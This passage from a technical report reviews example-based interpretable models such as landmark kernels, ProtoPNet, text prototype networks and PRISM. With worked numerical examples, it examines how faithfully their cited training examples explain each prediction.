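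$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to $j$, and $z_j$ is the total input to $j$. The small positive number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The relevance of unit $i$ is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds into. When the process reaches the first layer, every entry of $c$ has a relevance score, and each entry belongs to one landmark. The calculation takes one backward pass.

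In the right-hand column, unit B receives 1.289 from landmark 2 and −1.138 from landmark 1, which add up to 0.151. Its relevance is also 0.151, so the rule returns those same amounts to the landmarks. In the left-hand column, B is off and returns nothing. The score rises by only 10% between the two columns, but nearly all the credit moves from one landmark to the other. This shift is abrupt and occurs when the similarity passes 0.44 and B switches on.

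These weights are chosen to make the effect obvious, and in a network with hundreds of units one switch would usually matter less. Still, relevance describes only the network's current state for this input, so a user can't infer from it what would happen if the landmark were missing or the input were slightly different.

### From relevance scores to a sentence

A system with 500 relevance scores needs a rule for choosing which to show. Croce and colleagues call a landmark positively activated if its relevance is above zero and among the $k$ highest, and negatively activated if its relevance is below zero and among the $k$ lowest. They set $k$ to 5. The system then fills in one of three templates.

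| Template | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single | X is C since it recalls me of L | "What year did Oklahoma become a state?" is a number, like "The film Jaws was made in what year?" |
| Conjunctive | X is C since it recalls me of L and also of M | "How many Admirals are there in the U.S. Navy?" is a number, like "How many sides does an obelisk have?" and a question about the number of words in Spanish |
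| Contrastive | X is C since it recalls me of L, and it is not D since it does not recall me of N | "What is the sales tax in Minnesota?" is a number, like "What is the population of Mozambique?", and not an entity, unlike "What is a fear of slime?" |

The dataset's label for the sales tax question is "entity", so the prediction in the last row is wrong. Croce and colleagues still consider the explanation good, because the question could call for a definition or a percentage, and the two landmarks show which reading the system chose. The system also misclassified "Mexican pesos are worth what in U.S. dollars?" as a request for a description because of "What is the Bernoulli Principle?". This error is easier to catch, since every human judge in their experiment rated the explanation incoherent.

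A template can also be used to reject a class, though the explanation may be true but useless. For example, the system's explanation is that "What is angiotensin?" is not about a number because it differs from "What was Einstein's IQ?". A comparison with a more likely class would have been more informative.

To explain a prediction of class C, the system cites only positively activated landmarks labeled C. A landmark from another class may have raised the score more, but the user won't see it. If no activated landmark has the label C, the system gives the class without a reason. Rossini and colleagues note that this happens less often with a larger $k$, but the explanations then use landmarks that mattered less. For checking a doubtful prediction, it would be better to show the five landmarks with the highest scores and their labels, even when those labels differ from the predicted class.

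The wording of the explanations may also overstate how much the landmarks resemble the input. The 2018 templates had "similar to" where the later ones have "recalls me of", and the follow-up paper stresses that the landmarks need not be similar to the input. For "Where is the Mall of the America?" the system gave "What town was the setting for The Music Man?", which has the same kind of answer but hardly any of the same words. Similarity alone would be a poor guide to the class, since the kernel gives "What is the capital of Ethiopia?" and "What is the population of Nigeria?" a similarity of 0.98, although one asks for a place and the other for a number. The later layers have to separate such questions, so the opaque part of the network does much of the classifying.

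### What is built in

Although Croce and colleagues call the mechanism post-hoc, some of its steps are built in:

| Step | Part of the prediction? |
|---|---|
| Comparing the input with the landmarks | Yes |
| Projecting the similarities and passing them through the hidden layers | Yes, but the hidden layers are opaque |
| Scoring the relevance of each landmark | No, though the split is exact if there are no hidden layers |
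| Selecting landmarks and writing the sentence | No |

Rossini and colleagues argue that the explanation fully adheres to the decision process because the embedding is computed from similarities to real examples. This claim seems too strong, since the system discards landmarks whose labels don't fit. The architecture allows a builder who needs an exact account to leave out the hidden layers and check how much accuracy drops.

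Giffon, Ayache and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Networks with Adaptive Nyström Approximation*, built a landmark model for images that has no hidden layers after the projection. They put the landmark comparison on top of a trained image encoder, learned the projection matrix instead of computing it from $W$, and used a linear output. With between 2 and 128 landmarks, the model performed about as well as one with the usual layers on several datasets of small images. They wanted a network with fewer parameters, but the linear output also means the score can be divided exactly among the landmarks. This reverses the KDA's trade-off, because the kernel compares embeddings from an opaque encoder.

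### KREPES: landmarks for representations learned without labels

Many encoders now learn from unlabelled data. In self-supervised learning, the developer typically makes two altered versions of each item, such as two crops of a photograph, and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings. There is no class to explain at this stage, but one can still ask which training examples determined an input's embedding.

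*Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called KREPES. It extends representer points, an earlier way of tracing an ordinary classifier's output to its training data. KREPES explains an embedding and is not itself a classifier. Anyone who wants a label has to train a separate classifier on the embeddings, and the explanation doesn't cover that classifier.

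The method starts from a trained network and leaves it unchanged. It approximates the network by a kernel, the empirical neural tangent kernel, which counts two inputs as similar if small changes to the network's parameters would affect its outputs for both in the same way. It then writes the embedding of an input $x$ as a sum over landmarks:

$$f(x) = \sum_{l} k(x_l, x)\, a_l + \gamma$$

Each landmark $x_l$ has a list of coefficients $a_l$, and $\gamma$ is a constant shift. The coefficients start as the rows of $US^{-1/2}$, the projection matrix of the KDA, and so at first reflect only the kernel. KREPES then takes one large optimisation step towards a lower self-supervised loss, and the step changes each list by some amount $\Delta a_l$. The influence of a landmark on an input is

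$$I_l = k(x_l, x) \cdot \lVert \Delta a_l \rVert$$

A landmark ranks high if it is similar to the input and its coefficients changed a lot. A landmark with a similarity of 0.8 and a change of 0.1 scores 0.08, while one with a similarity of 0.4 and a change of 0.3 scores 0.12, so the less similar landmark ranks first. The score measures the size of each landmark's effect on the embedding but not its direction, so the effects of two top-ranked landmarks may largely cancel each other out.

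Zarvandi and colleagues used 1,000 landmarks for most datasets and 2,000 for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images. They checked the rankings against class labels that the method had not used. On census income data, the top-ranked landmark had the same class as the input 87.2% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the landmark nearest in embedding space. On forest cover data, the figures were 77.2% and 55.0%.

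They also used the landmarks to look for bias. On the census data, the most influential landmarks matched the input in gender and family relationship much more than randomly chosen people did, while education and occupation mattered far less. On a set of face photographs, the top landmark for a Black person was another Black person 77% of the time. For an Indian person, the top landmark was Indian only 30% of the time and Middle Eastern 23%. Zarvandi and colleagues interpreted this as bias in the representation. The choice of landmarks could also contribute, because people from a group with few landmarks will more often be matched with someone from another group.

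All of this describes the kernel approximation, not the original network. The approximation is good but imperfect. In the main comparison, classifiers trained on the two kinds of embedding differed in accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, and the rank correlation between their class probabilities was 0.78 to 0.88 (1 would mean identical rankings).

### CAIRN: whether the top of the list is stable

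A list of the five most influential landmarks is only useful if it would come out much the same on another run. Mukherjee, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Approximation for Interpretable Representer Landmarks*, examine this with a framework called CAIRN, which builds on KREPES and likewise explains representations instead of classifying. They count four approximations behind such a list:

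- **Output heads.** The kernel should average over all the network's outputs, but the system uses a few random mixtures of them, called heads. KREPES uses one.
- **Sketch.** The system compresses the gradients, which have one entry per parameter, to a much shorter list by random rotation and sampling.
- **Landmarks.** A small sample stands in for the whole training set.
- **Coefficient fit.** The coefficients depend on how the optimisation ran and when it stopped.

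For the heads and the sketch, Mukherjee and colleagues derive the exact variance of a kernel value. With $h$ heads and a sketch that keeps $s$ of $P$ entries, it has the form

$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = \frac{a}{h} + \frac{P-s}{(P-1)\,s}\left(b + \frac{g}{h}\right)$$

where $a$, $b$ and $g$ depend on the two inputs and are never negative. More heads reduce the terms with $a$ and $g$, but if all heads share one sketch, only a wider sketch reduces the term with $b$. If the sketch keeps everything, $s = P$ and the second part disappears. The formula for the sketch agreed with measurements to within 4%, whereas standard bounds overstated the variance by up to 2.5 times.

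The errors can be large. On a small test network with eight outputs, using one head gave a standard deviation of about half the kernel value. With 16 heads, it would be about an eighth.

**The certificate.** To test a list, the system recomputes the scores with fresh random heads and a fresh sketch, and gives landmark $l$ a margin of error:

$$\varepsilon_l = \omega_l \sqrt{V_l / \delta_l}$$

Here $\omega_l$ is the size of the coefficient change, $V_l$ is an upper bound on the variance of the kernel value, and $\delta_l$ is the landmark's share of the total error probability $\delta$ that the user will accept. The system certifies the top $K$ landmarks only if each of their scores minus its margin exceeds every other landmark's score plus its margin. The probability of certifying a wrong list for that input is then at most $\delta$.

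The margins are wide because they are based on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution of errors. With 1,000 landmarks, $\delta$ at 5% and equal shares, each margin is at least 141 standard deviations. A certificate is therefore strong evidence that the kernel error didn't affect the list, but a missing certificate is only weak evidence that it did.

**Refitting.** The certificate takes the fitted coefficients as given. If the system also fits them again, $\omega_l$ varies too. Write $\bar\omega$ and $\tau^2$ for its mean and variance, $\kappa$ for the exact kernel value and $V$ for the variance of the estimated one. The variance of the score is

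$$V\bar\omega^2 + \kappa^2\tau^2 + V\tau^2$$

A better kernel estimate shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one, so more computation on the kernel cannot reduce the margin below a certain minimum. If that minimum is too wide to separate the top $K$ from the rest, CAIRN reports the list as "fit-limited".

Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate this with a synthetic network and 12 landmarks. The fifth and sixth scores differed by 0.0000251, while the minimum margin from refitting was 0.000701, or 28 times the gap, so even a perfect kernel could not have certified the top five. The margin is several standard deviations wide, so a typical change in the scores would be smaller than 28 times the gap. With 12 landmarks and $\delta$ at 5%, for example, the margin would be about 15 standard deviations. They also point out that overlapping margins don't prove a list is unstable, and that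 they estimated the variance from a limited number of runs.

On real data, the rankings were more stable than this example suggests. With the same landmarks and starting coefficients, three training runs produced almost the same set of ten landmarks whose coefficients changed most, both on the census data and on handwritten digits. The overlap was between 0.97 and 1, where 1 means the same ten every time.

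A stable list can still contain the wrong landmarks. Mukherjee and colleagues deleted the top ten landmarks from the sum and compared the damage with the damage from each of 30 random deletions of the same size. For the digits, deleting the top ten did more damage than at least 90% of the random deletions under all three self-supervised losses they tried. For the census data, it did more damage than 97% of the random deletions under one loss, but 7% and 0% under the other two. Zarvandi and colleagues had found a clear effect on census data with a different deletion test, in which removing the top ten lowered a classifier's confidence by about 0.05 and random deletions lowered it by 0.0003 or less. These conflicting results suggest that the ranking depends on details of the fit, and that a builder should run a deletion test on the system actually in use.

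**Gaps in the landmark set.** A set of landmarks can represent the data well on average and still leave out a class. The usual measure of quality is the share of the kernel's total that the landmarks fail to capture, which was 0.36 in the two-landmark example. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that this share can be small even if a rare class has no landmarks. On the census data, one selection method left almost the same share uncaptured in every run, but the number of landmarks a user had to read from the top of the list to see both income classes ranged from 2 to 21.

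A KDA can also end up with no landmark for a rare label. In their second task, Croce and colleagues drew 200 landmarks from about 1,300 labelled phrases in commands to a robot, with about 60 possible labels. A label with 13 examples would have roughly an 11% chance of getting no landmark. The network could still predict that label, but it could not support the prediction with an example of it. Drawing at least a few landmarks from every class would prevent this.

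A KDA computes its kernel values exactly, so it has no error from heads or sketches. Its results can still vary with the random choice of landmarks and the training of the hidden layers. A builder can measure the effect of training by keeping the landmarks fixed, training the network several times, and counting how often the same landmark ranks first for the same question.

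## Learning prototypes and tying them to training examples

A KDA draws its landmarks at random from the training set. A prototype network learns its reference points together with the encoder, so it can put them where they help most, but they may then match no training example. Some designs make each reference point match a training example, while others only bring it closer to one, and this difference determines what a user can conclude from the examples shown.

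### Two pulls and a decoder

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a prototype network to classify handwritten digits. The network contains an autoencoder, whose encoder reduces a 784-pixel picture to an embedding of 40 numbers and whose decoder learns to reconstruct the picture from them. The network also learns 15 prototypes. Each prototype is also a list of 40 numbers, so the decoder can turn it into a picture. To classify a picture, the network computes the squared distance from the picture's embedding to each prototype, and a linear layer and a softmax turn the 15 distances into probabilities for the ten digits.

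Training minimises a sum of four terms. Two of them are the usual classification loss and the decoder's error in redrawing the pictures. The other two tie the $m$ prototypes $p_j$ to the embeddings $h_i$ of the $n$ training examples:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \lVert p_j - h_i \rVert^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \lVert h_i - p_j \rVert^2$$

$R_1$ pulls each prototype towards its nearest training example, and $R_2$ pulls each training example towards its nearest prototype. To see why the network needs both, suppose embeddings are single numbers and the only three training examples are at 0, 1 and 5.

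| Prototypes at | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 5.33 | The example at 5 has no prototype near it |
| 0.5, 5 and 20 | 75.08 | 0.17 | The prototype at 20 resembles nothing |
| 0.5 and 5 | 0.13 | 0.17 | None, but 0.5 is not a training example |

Li and colleagues saw both failures when they trained the network on pictures of cars from 11 angles. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes didn't look like real pictures. Without $R_2$, some prototypes resembled one another and the set did not cover the data.

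Even with the two terms, a prototype can settle between several examples and match none of them, as the last row of the table shows. Training makes this more likely because it searches for each prototype's nearest example only within the current minibatch (250 pictures for the digits), so the target changes at every step.

Li and colleagues published the final layer's weights and the distances for one picture of a 6, so anyone can redo the sum.

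| Prototypes | Distance from the picture | Weight for class 6 | Contribution to the score of class 6 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three that look like a 6 | 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41 | −11.20, −11.12 and −10.56 | −9.2 |
| The other twelve | 0.70 to 1.69 | 0.43 to 4.40 | 33.6 |
| Total | | | 24.3 |

The prototypes that resemble the picture only subtract from the score, in proportion to their distance, and here the distances are small. The runner-up is class 0, with a score of about 10.2 after losing 18.0 because the prototype that looks like a 0 is 0.70 away. "This is a 6 because it is close to this 6" is therefore a fair summary, but the network reaches the answer largely by penalising the other digits for being far away.

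The final layer can also let several classes share a prototype. One prototype that looks like a 2 had strong negative weights for 7 and 8 as well as for 2. Li and colleagues point out that hiding the tail of this digit would leave a 7, and joining two of its ends would make an 8.

This system shows the user the decoder's drawing of a prototype, not a training example. The car prototypes all had the same average colour, and the clothing prototypes lacked details such as stripes and collars, which suggests that the network ignored colour in cars and those details in clothing. But the quality of the drawings depends on the decoder, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that this one failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs. Their own network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder.

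### ProtoPNet: comparing parts of pictures

Chen and colleagues wanted a network that could justify its identification of a bird's species by pointing to the bird's head or wing. Their encoder turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of embeddings, one for each region. Each prototype is the size of one grid cell, so it can represent a part of a bird. The network has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, or 2,000 in all.

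For each prototype $p_j$, the network finds the cell $z$ that is closest to it and computes a similarity score:

$$g_j = \max_{z}\; \log\left(\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}\right)$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give scores of 0.69, 2.40 and 4.61. The score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero, so one very close match can outweigh several weaker ones. A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores for each species.

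In one of the paper's examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype. For each match, the user sees the score, the training photograph the prototype came from, and the test photograph with a box around the matching part.

Training has three stages, and the builder can repeat the cycle.

1. The network learns the encoder and the prototypes while the final layer stays fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. One extra loss term, the cluster cost, pulls some patch of each picture towards a prototype of the right class. Another, the separation cost, pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes.
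2. The projection replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest training patch from the same class.
3. The final layer learns its weights while everything else stays fixed. A penalty drives the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

The cluster cost is $R_2$ limited to the right class. ProtoPNet has no counterpart to $R_1$, because the projection does the same job exactly.

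For example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against one of Brewer's sparrow. With the fixed weights of the first stage, these two prototypes together contribute 3.954 − 0.724 = 3.23 to the score for clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 1.977 = −0.53 to the score for Brewer's sparrow. A head prototype that matched both species equally well would help neither much, so the encoder has to learn features that distinguish them.

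### What the projection guarantees

After the projection, every prototype is the embedding of a real training patch, so the network's similarity score is exactly the similarity between the embeddings of the input's patch and the training patch shown to the user.

Without the projection, the user sees the training patch nearest to the prototype, which may differ from the prototype itself. Suppose a learned prototype is at (0, 0), the nearest training patch is at (0.6, 0) and the input's patch is at (−0.6, 0). The input's squared distance to the prototype is 0.36, for a score of 1.33. Its squared distance to the training patch is 1.44, which would score only 0.53. The user would see the training patch next to a score of 1.33 and overestimate how similar the network finds it to the input's patch. The input's unsquared distances to the prototype and the training patch can't differ by more than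 the distance between those two, which is 0.6 here. A builder who skips the projection should therefore report this distance for each prototype.

Moving the prototypes can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for any picture that the network classified correctly beforehand. Their theorem assumes that each class has the same number of prototypes, $m'$, and that each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. Each prototype must also move only a small part of its distance from the picture's nearest patch, and that patch must still be the nearest afterwards. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how far they may move. At $\delta = 0.5$, the limit is about 22% of the distance for prototypes of the right class, which must already be fairly close to the picture, and about 18% for the others. The score of the right class then falls by at most

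$$\Delta = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and no other score rises by more than $\Delta$. If the top two scores were at least $2\Delta$ apart, the prediction stays the same.

With ten prototypes per class and $\delta = 0.5$, the scores have to be at least 16.2 apart. The required gap is at least 13.8 for any $\delta$, which is large given that the woodpecker's head and wing together scored 10.9. The trained weights also need not be exactly 1 and 0. The theorem makes it plausible that moving the prototypes slightly does little harm, but a builder still has to measure accuracy before and after the projection.

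Training the encoder further would change the patch's embedding, and the stored prototype would no longer equal it. The final stage therefore trains only the last layer.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its decision layer is simple and linear, it relies only on prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The projection ensures that a prototype is a real part of the data, but not that it is a meaningful one, and some prototypes end up on patches of background. Chen and colleagues found that the nearest training patches of such a prototype usually come from several classes, which gives a simple rule for removing it automatically.

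The box around a matching part also may not show the user everything that made two patches similar. The system draws the box by enlarging the grid of 49 scores to the size of the photograph and enclosing the highest-scoring 5% of pixels, but the embedding of a grid cell can depend on pixels outside that box.

### Prototypes for text

Neither a decoder nor a grid works well with text. Most points in a sentence encoder's space do not correspond to any sentence, so a decoder often has no correct output for a prototype. A grid works less well than it does with images because a phrase is harder to separate from its context than a patch of a photograph is. Designers of text classifiers have mostly kept the prototype layer and looked for other ways to show what a prototype means.

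**ProtoTEx** (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) detects propaganda in news sentences. It keeps $R_1$ and $R_2$ but drops the decoder, because the reconstruction loss made training unstable. To explain a decision, it finds the prototypes that influenced it most and shows the training sentences closest to them. For an input describing a scandal that had "set off a feeding frenzy", the examples included a sentence calling an investigation a "witch hunt".

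The explanation links the input to a prototype, and the prototype to a nearby training sentence. The input and the sentence may both be close to the prototype but on opposite sides of it, as in the example with (0, 0) above. Das and colleagues call the explanations faithful by design because the prototypes feed directly into the linear layer. The prototypes are faithful in this sense, but the training sentences aren't used in the prediction.

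Das and colleagues had two further problems with this task. The first was that sentences without propaganda have little in common except the absence of propaganda, so there is no typical example to learn. They reserved one of their 20 prototypes for this class and trained it separately from the others, which also made the classifier considerably more accurate. The second problem was that many prototypes had the same nearest training sentences. The five nearest sentences for each of the 20 prototypes could include up to 100 different sentences, but at first there were only 17. Normalising the distances increased this to 88, and almost every sentence was then listed for only one prototype.

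**Proto-Trex**, described in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021), projects a prototype onto a training example only when the prototype stands for a whole text. It replaces the prototype with the embedding of the nearest training text and then retrains the final layer, as in ProtoPNet. When a prototype stands for a few words, the system keeps the learned point and uses the nearest training phrase only as a caption. Friedrich and colleagues found projection unsuitable for word embeddings because these depend strongly on context.

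Each prototype appears with an importance score, which is its cosine similarity to the input times its weight in the final layer. The input in this example was "I really like the good food and kind service here."

| Prototype (start of the review) | Similarity | Weight | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oliver Rocks! Great hidden gem" | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
| "Incredibly delicious!!! Service was great" | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
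| "I found this place very inviting and welcoming" | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| "This place is really high quality" | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The least similar of the four reviews matters most because its weight is so large. This couldn't happen in a DWAC, where an example's influence depends only on its distance. Sorting by similarity would put the most important example last here, so a prototype system should sort its examples by importance and show both similarity and weight.

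Friedrich and colleagues also tested how much the top prototype matters by removing it for each test input. On movie reviews, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% for a network with whole-text prototypes and from 85% to 50%, which is chance level, for one with word-level prototypes. The word-level network's decisions therefore depend heavily on a single prototype.

Their system lets users edit the prototypes. In one example, a user replaced a long complaint about a restaurant with "They offer a bad service." The shorter sentence reads better, and the change did not reduce accuracy. However, a prototype written by the user is no longer a training example, so it doesn't show what the network learned from.

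*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) also uses the word "projection", but for a different operation. It finds the nearest training text of the same class and assigns that text's wording to the prototype, without moving the prototype. A reader who knows ProtoPNet could easily assume the stronger guarantee that the prototype has been moved to match a training example.

Xie and colleagues allow any number of prototypes per class and often use hundreds. Accuracy rose with the number of prototypes until there were about 1,000, then levelled off. They attribute this to the encoder's embeddings, which have 1,024 numbers, so adding prototypes can't extract much more information from them. With 1,000 prototypes, the full list of similarities is about as long as the embedding it was meant to explain, and the user relies on the few highest.

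Training moves $K$ prototypes of the same class toward each training text at once. The share of prototypes matched to a training text that no other prototype used was highest with $K = 1$. With larger values, many prototypes shared a text, but accuracy rose slightly. If the explanations matter, keeping $K$ low is probably worth the small loss in accuracy.

*ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) matches each prototype with the part of the input that fits it best. A review such as "The visuals were stunning, but the plot was too predictable" contains two opinions, and a prototype for the whole text would mix them together. ProtoLens cuts the text into short overlapping pieces, compares each piece with the prototype, and fits a set of bell curves to the similarities along the text. The centre and width of the most heavily weighted curve determine where the matching passage starts and ends.

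To keep the prototypes meaningful, the system moves them during training. It first clusters all training sentences and keeps the 50 nearest to each cluster centre as candidates. It then moves each prototype towards the average of its three nearest candidates. A distant prototype moves by a fixed step, and a close one moves almost all the way. This shifts the prototypes less abruptly than a projection would, but gives a weaker guarantee that each one corresponds to a training sentence, because its target is an average of three.

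**ProtoSurE.** The newest of these designs explains a large language model that somebody else has trained. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, train a small prototype classifier to imitate the labels that the large model assigns. It splits a text into sentences, compares each sentence with the prototypes, and adds up the results. The paper illustrates this with a hotel review:

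| Topic of the sentence | Topic of the closest prototype | Similarity × weight | Contribution to "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless room, comfortable bed | Cleanliness | 0.92 × 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Service | Service | 0.88 × 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Breakfast | Breakfast | 0.75 × 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Total | | | 2.02 |

The score for "negative" was 0.45, so the classifier predicted "positive". The prototypes start as cluster centres of the training sentences, and the real sentence nearest to each prototype is its caption.

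The explanation is built in for the small classifier but post-hoc for the large model. The two agreed on 89.6% of labels on average, so for about one text in ten the sum explains a label the large model did not give. The training sentences also come from the small classifier's data, which can be as small as 128 texts, so they don't show what the large model learned from.

The systems differ most in where the prototypes end up:

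| System | Position of a prototype at prediction time | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTEx | A learned point, near training sentences | The sentences nearest to the influential prototypes |
| Proto-Trex, whole texts | Exactly on a training text | That text |
| Proto-Trex, word level | A learned point | The nearest training phrase |
| Proto-lm | A learned point | The nearest training text of the same class |
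| ProtoLens | Near the average of three training sentences | A training sentence and the matching passage of the input |
| ProtoSurE | A cluster centre, which training may adjust | The nearest training sentence, for each sentence of the input |

Only the whole-text version of Proto-Trex gives the same guarantee as ProtoPNet, and it seems the best choice when someone has to defend individual decisions. If the texts are long and mixed, the passages that ProtoLens picks out may help the reader more than an exact match with one training text.

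### SelfExplain: retrieval beside the prediction

A classifier can also retrieve training text without using it to choose the label. In SelfExplain, which Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) built for short texts, an ordinary softmax layer produces the label. A second layer searches all phrases in the training set and retrieves the five or ten whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the input. During training, this layer also predicts the label from the phrases it retrieves, and its errors count towards the loss.

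Rajagopal and colleagues call the result self-explaining. In this report's terms, the retrieved phrases aren't a built-in explanation, because deleting the phrase store after training would leave every prediction unchanged. The extra loss does shape the encoder, and on a set of movie reviews the retrieval layer and the softmax layer always gave the same label, but two layers can arrive at the same label for different reasons.

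The retrieved phrases can have nothing in common with the input except sentiment. The review "the iditarod lasts for days - this just felt like it did" jokingly compares a dull film to a long sled-dog race. It was labeled "negative", and the phrases retrieved for it included "exploitation piece" and "heart attack".

In another test, a new classifier that saw only the retrieved phrases predicted the sentiment correctly 93% of the time, compared with 90% for one that saw the full review. Rajagopal and colleagues take this as evidence that the phrases reflect the model's predictions well. The result shows that the label can be predicted from the phrases, but not that the phrases influenced it, since the encoder had already separated positive from negative text before the search began.

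### PRISM: choosing the next word

A language model that writes text is also a classifier. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Its encoder turns the text into an embedding $z$, usually called the hidden state. The linear layer, here a matrix $W$, then gives each token a score, called a logit, and the usual softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

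In December 2025, the company Guide Labs announced a family of language models with prototypes in this last step. As Ley and Adebayo (2025) explain in *PRISM*, a final layer like ProtoPNet's would need a weight for every pair of prototype and token. With 2,000 prototypes and 50,000 tokens, that makes 100 million weights. PRISM avoids this by putting the prototypes in the same space as the hidden state and reusing $W$. The largest model has 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes. For each token, it goes through four steps:

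1. It computes the cosine similarity between $z$ and every prototype and replaces negative values with zero.
2. It keeps only the $k$ highest values, $a_i$, and sets the rest to zero.
3. It adds up the selected prototypes, each multiplied by its value, to get an approximation $\hat z = \sum_i a_i p_i$ of the hidden state.
4. It computes the residual $r = z - \hat z$, which is whatever the prototypes missed, and adds it back.

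Because multiplication by $W$ is linear, the logits split into one part for each selected prototype and one for the residual:

$$\ell = Wz = \sum_i a_i\,(W p_i) + W r$$

The vector $Wp_i$ is fixed after training and shows which tokens prototype $i$ favours. An optional scaling factor on the similarities does not affect the principle.

A PRISM model gave plausible continuations such as "glue" and "love" for the sentence "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little". If the hidden state had only two numbers, (1.2, 0.9), and the prototypes were at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the similarities would be 0.8 and 0.6, the approximation would be (0.8, 0.6) and the residual would be (0.4, 0.3). In this simplified example, the rows of $W$ are (2, 1) for "glue" and (−1, 2) for "love".

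| | "glue" | "love" | Lead of "glue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 2.4 |
| Prototype 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Residual | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Logit | 3.3 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

Ley and Adebayo exclude negative similarities so that predictions rest only on what the text resembles. The exclusion applies only to similarities, so a selected prototype can still lower a token's logit, as prototype 1 does with "love".

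### How much the prototypes carry

Adding the residual restores the original hidden state exactly, so the logits are always $Wz$, whatever the prototypes are. Replacing a trained model's prototypes with random vectors would not change the text it generates, and the decomposition would still add up. The next-token loss therefore doesn't depend on the prototypes. Only the other loss terms train them. These are a penalty on the size of the residual and two clustering terms, which are $R_1$ and $R_2$ with cosine similarity instead of distance.

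The decomposition is therefore exact without being informative in itself. How much it explains depends on how much of the prediction passes through the prototypes, and the way of measuring this matters. In the example, suppose that prototype 1 were at (0.6, 0.8) instead of (1, 0):

| Prototype 1 at | Logit of "glue" | Share from prototypes | Lead over "love" | Share from prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
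| (1, 0) | 3.3 | 67% | 2.7 | 67% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 3.3 | 76% | 2.7 | 13% |

The second set of prototypes supports both words almost equally, so the residual decides between them, even though this set explains more of the logit of "glue". The lead, meaning the difference between the two words' logits, is the better measure because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ley and Adebayo say the split between prototypes and residual is straightforward to measure, but they give no overall figure. Users need the prototypes' share of the lead for each token, because a low share is a reason to distrust the explanation.

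The residual also affects experiments that switch off a prototype, because recomputing it afterwards would put back exactly what the experiment had removed. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore hold the residual constant when they weaken or strengthen a prototype in *Prototype Language Models*, a full paper on PRISM by a team that includes both people who wrote the announcement. Such tests do show what a prototype contributes to the text.

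### What the training snippets show

Ley and Adebayo attach training data to a prototype by running the trained model over the training text once and saving the positions where the prototype is most active. When the model generates a token, it looks up the saved snippets for the selected prototypes and weights them by the similarities. This needs no further search, so explaining a token takes hardly more computation than generating it.

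The snippets are the passages nearest to a prototype, and nearness doesn't show that they caused the output. The announcement therefore claims too much when it presents them as the training samples the model relies on. Every passage in the training data helped to shape the encoder, $W$ and the prototypes. If the developers removed the saved snippets and trained again, thousands of similar passages might produce the same prototype. A search of text the model never saw in training might also return snippets that look just as convincing. Ley and Adebayo report that the similarity of the best matches levels off after the search has covered about 1% of the data, which suggests that the snippets are good illustrations but far from the only possible ones.

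PRISM has no projection either. Ley and colleagues explain that each position in the training text has one observed next token, whereas a prototype should represent a range of likely ones. They treat a prototype as the centre of a cluster and leave a stricter tie to training examples for future work. To show that the prototypes stay close to real text, they report the average cosine similarity between a prototype and its nearest position in a large validation sample. It was about 0.94 to 1.00, and 0.94 corresponds to an angle of 20 degrees. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the typical similarity between two unrelated positions, because the hidden states of a language model can all point in roughly similar directions.

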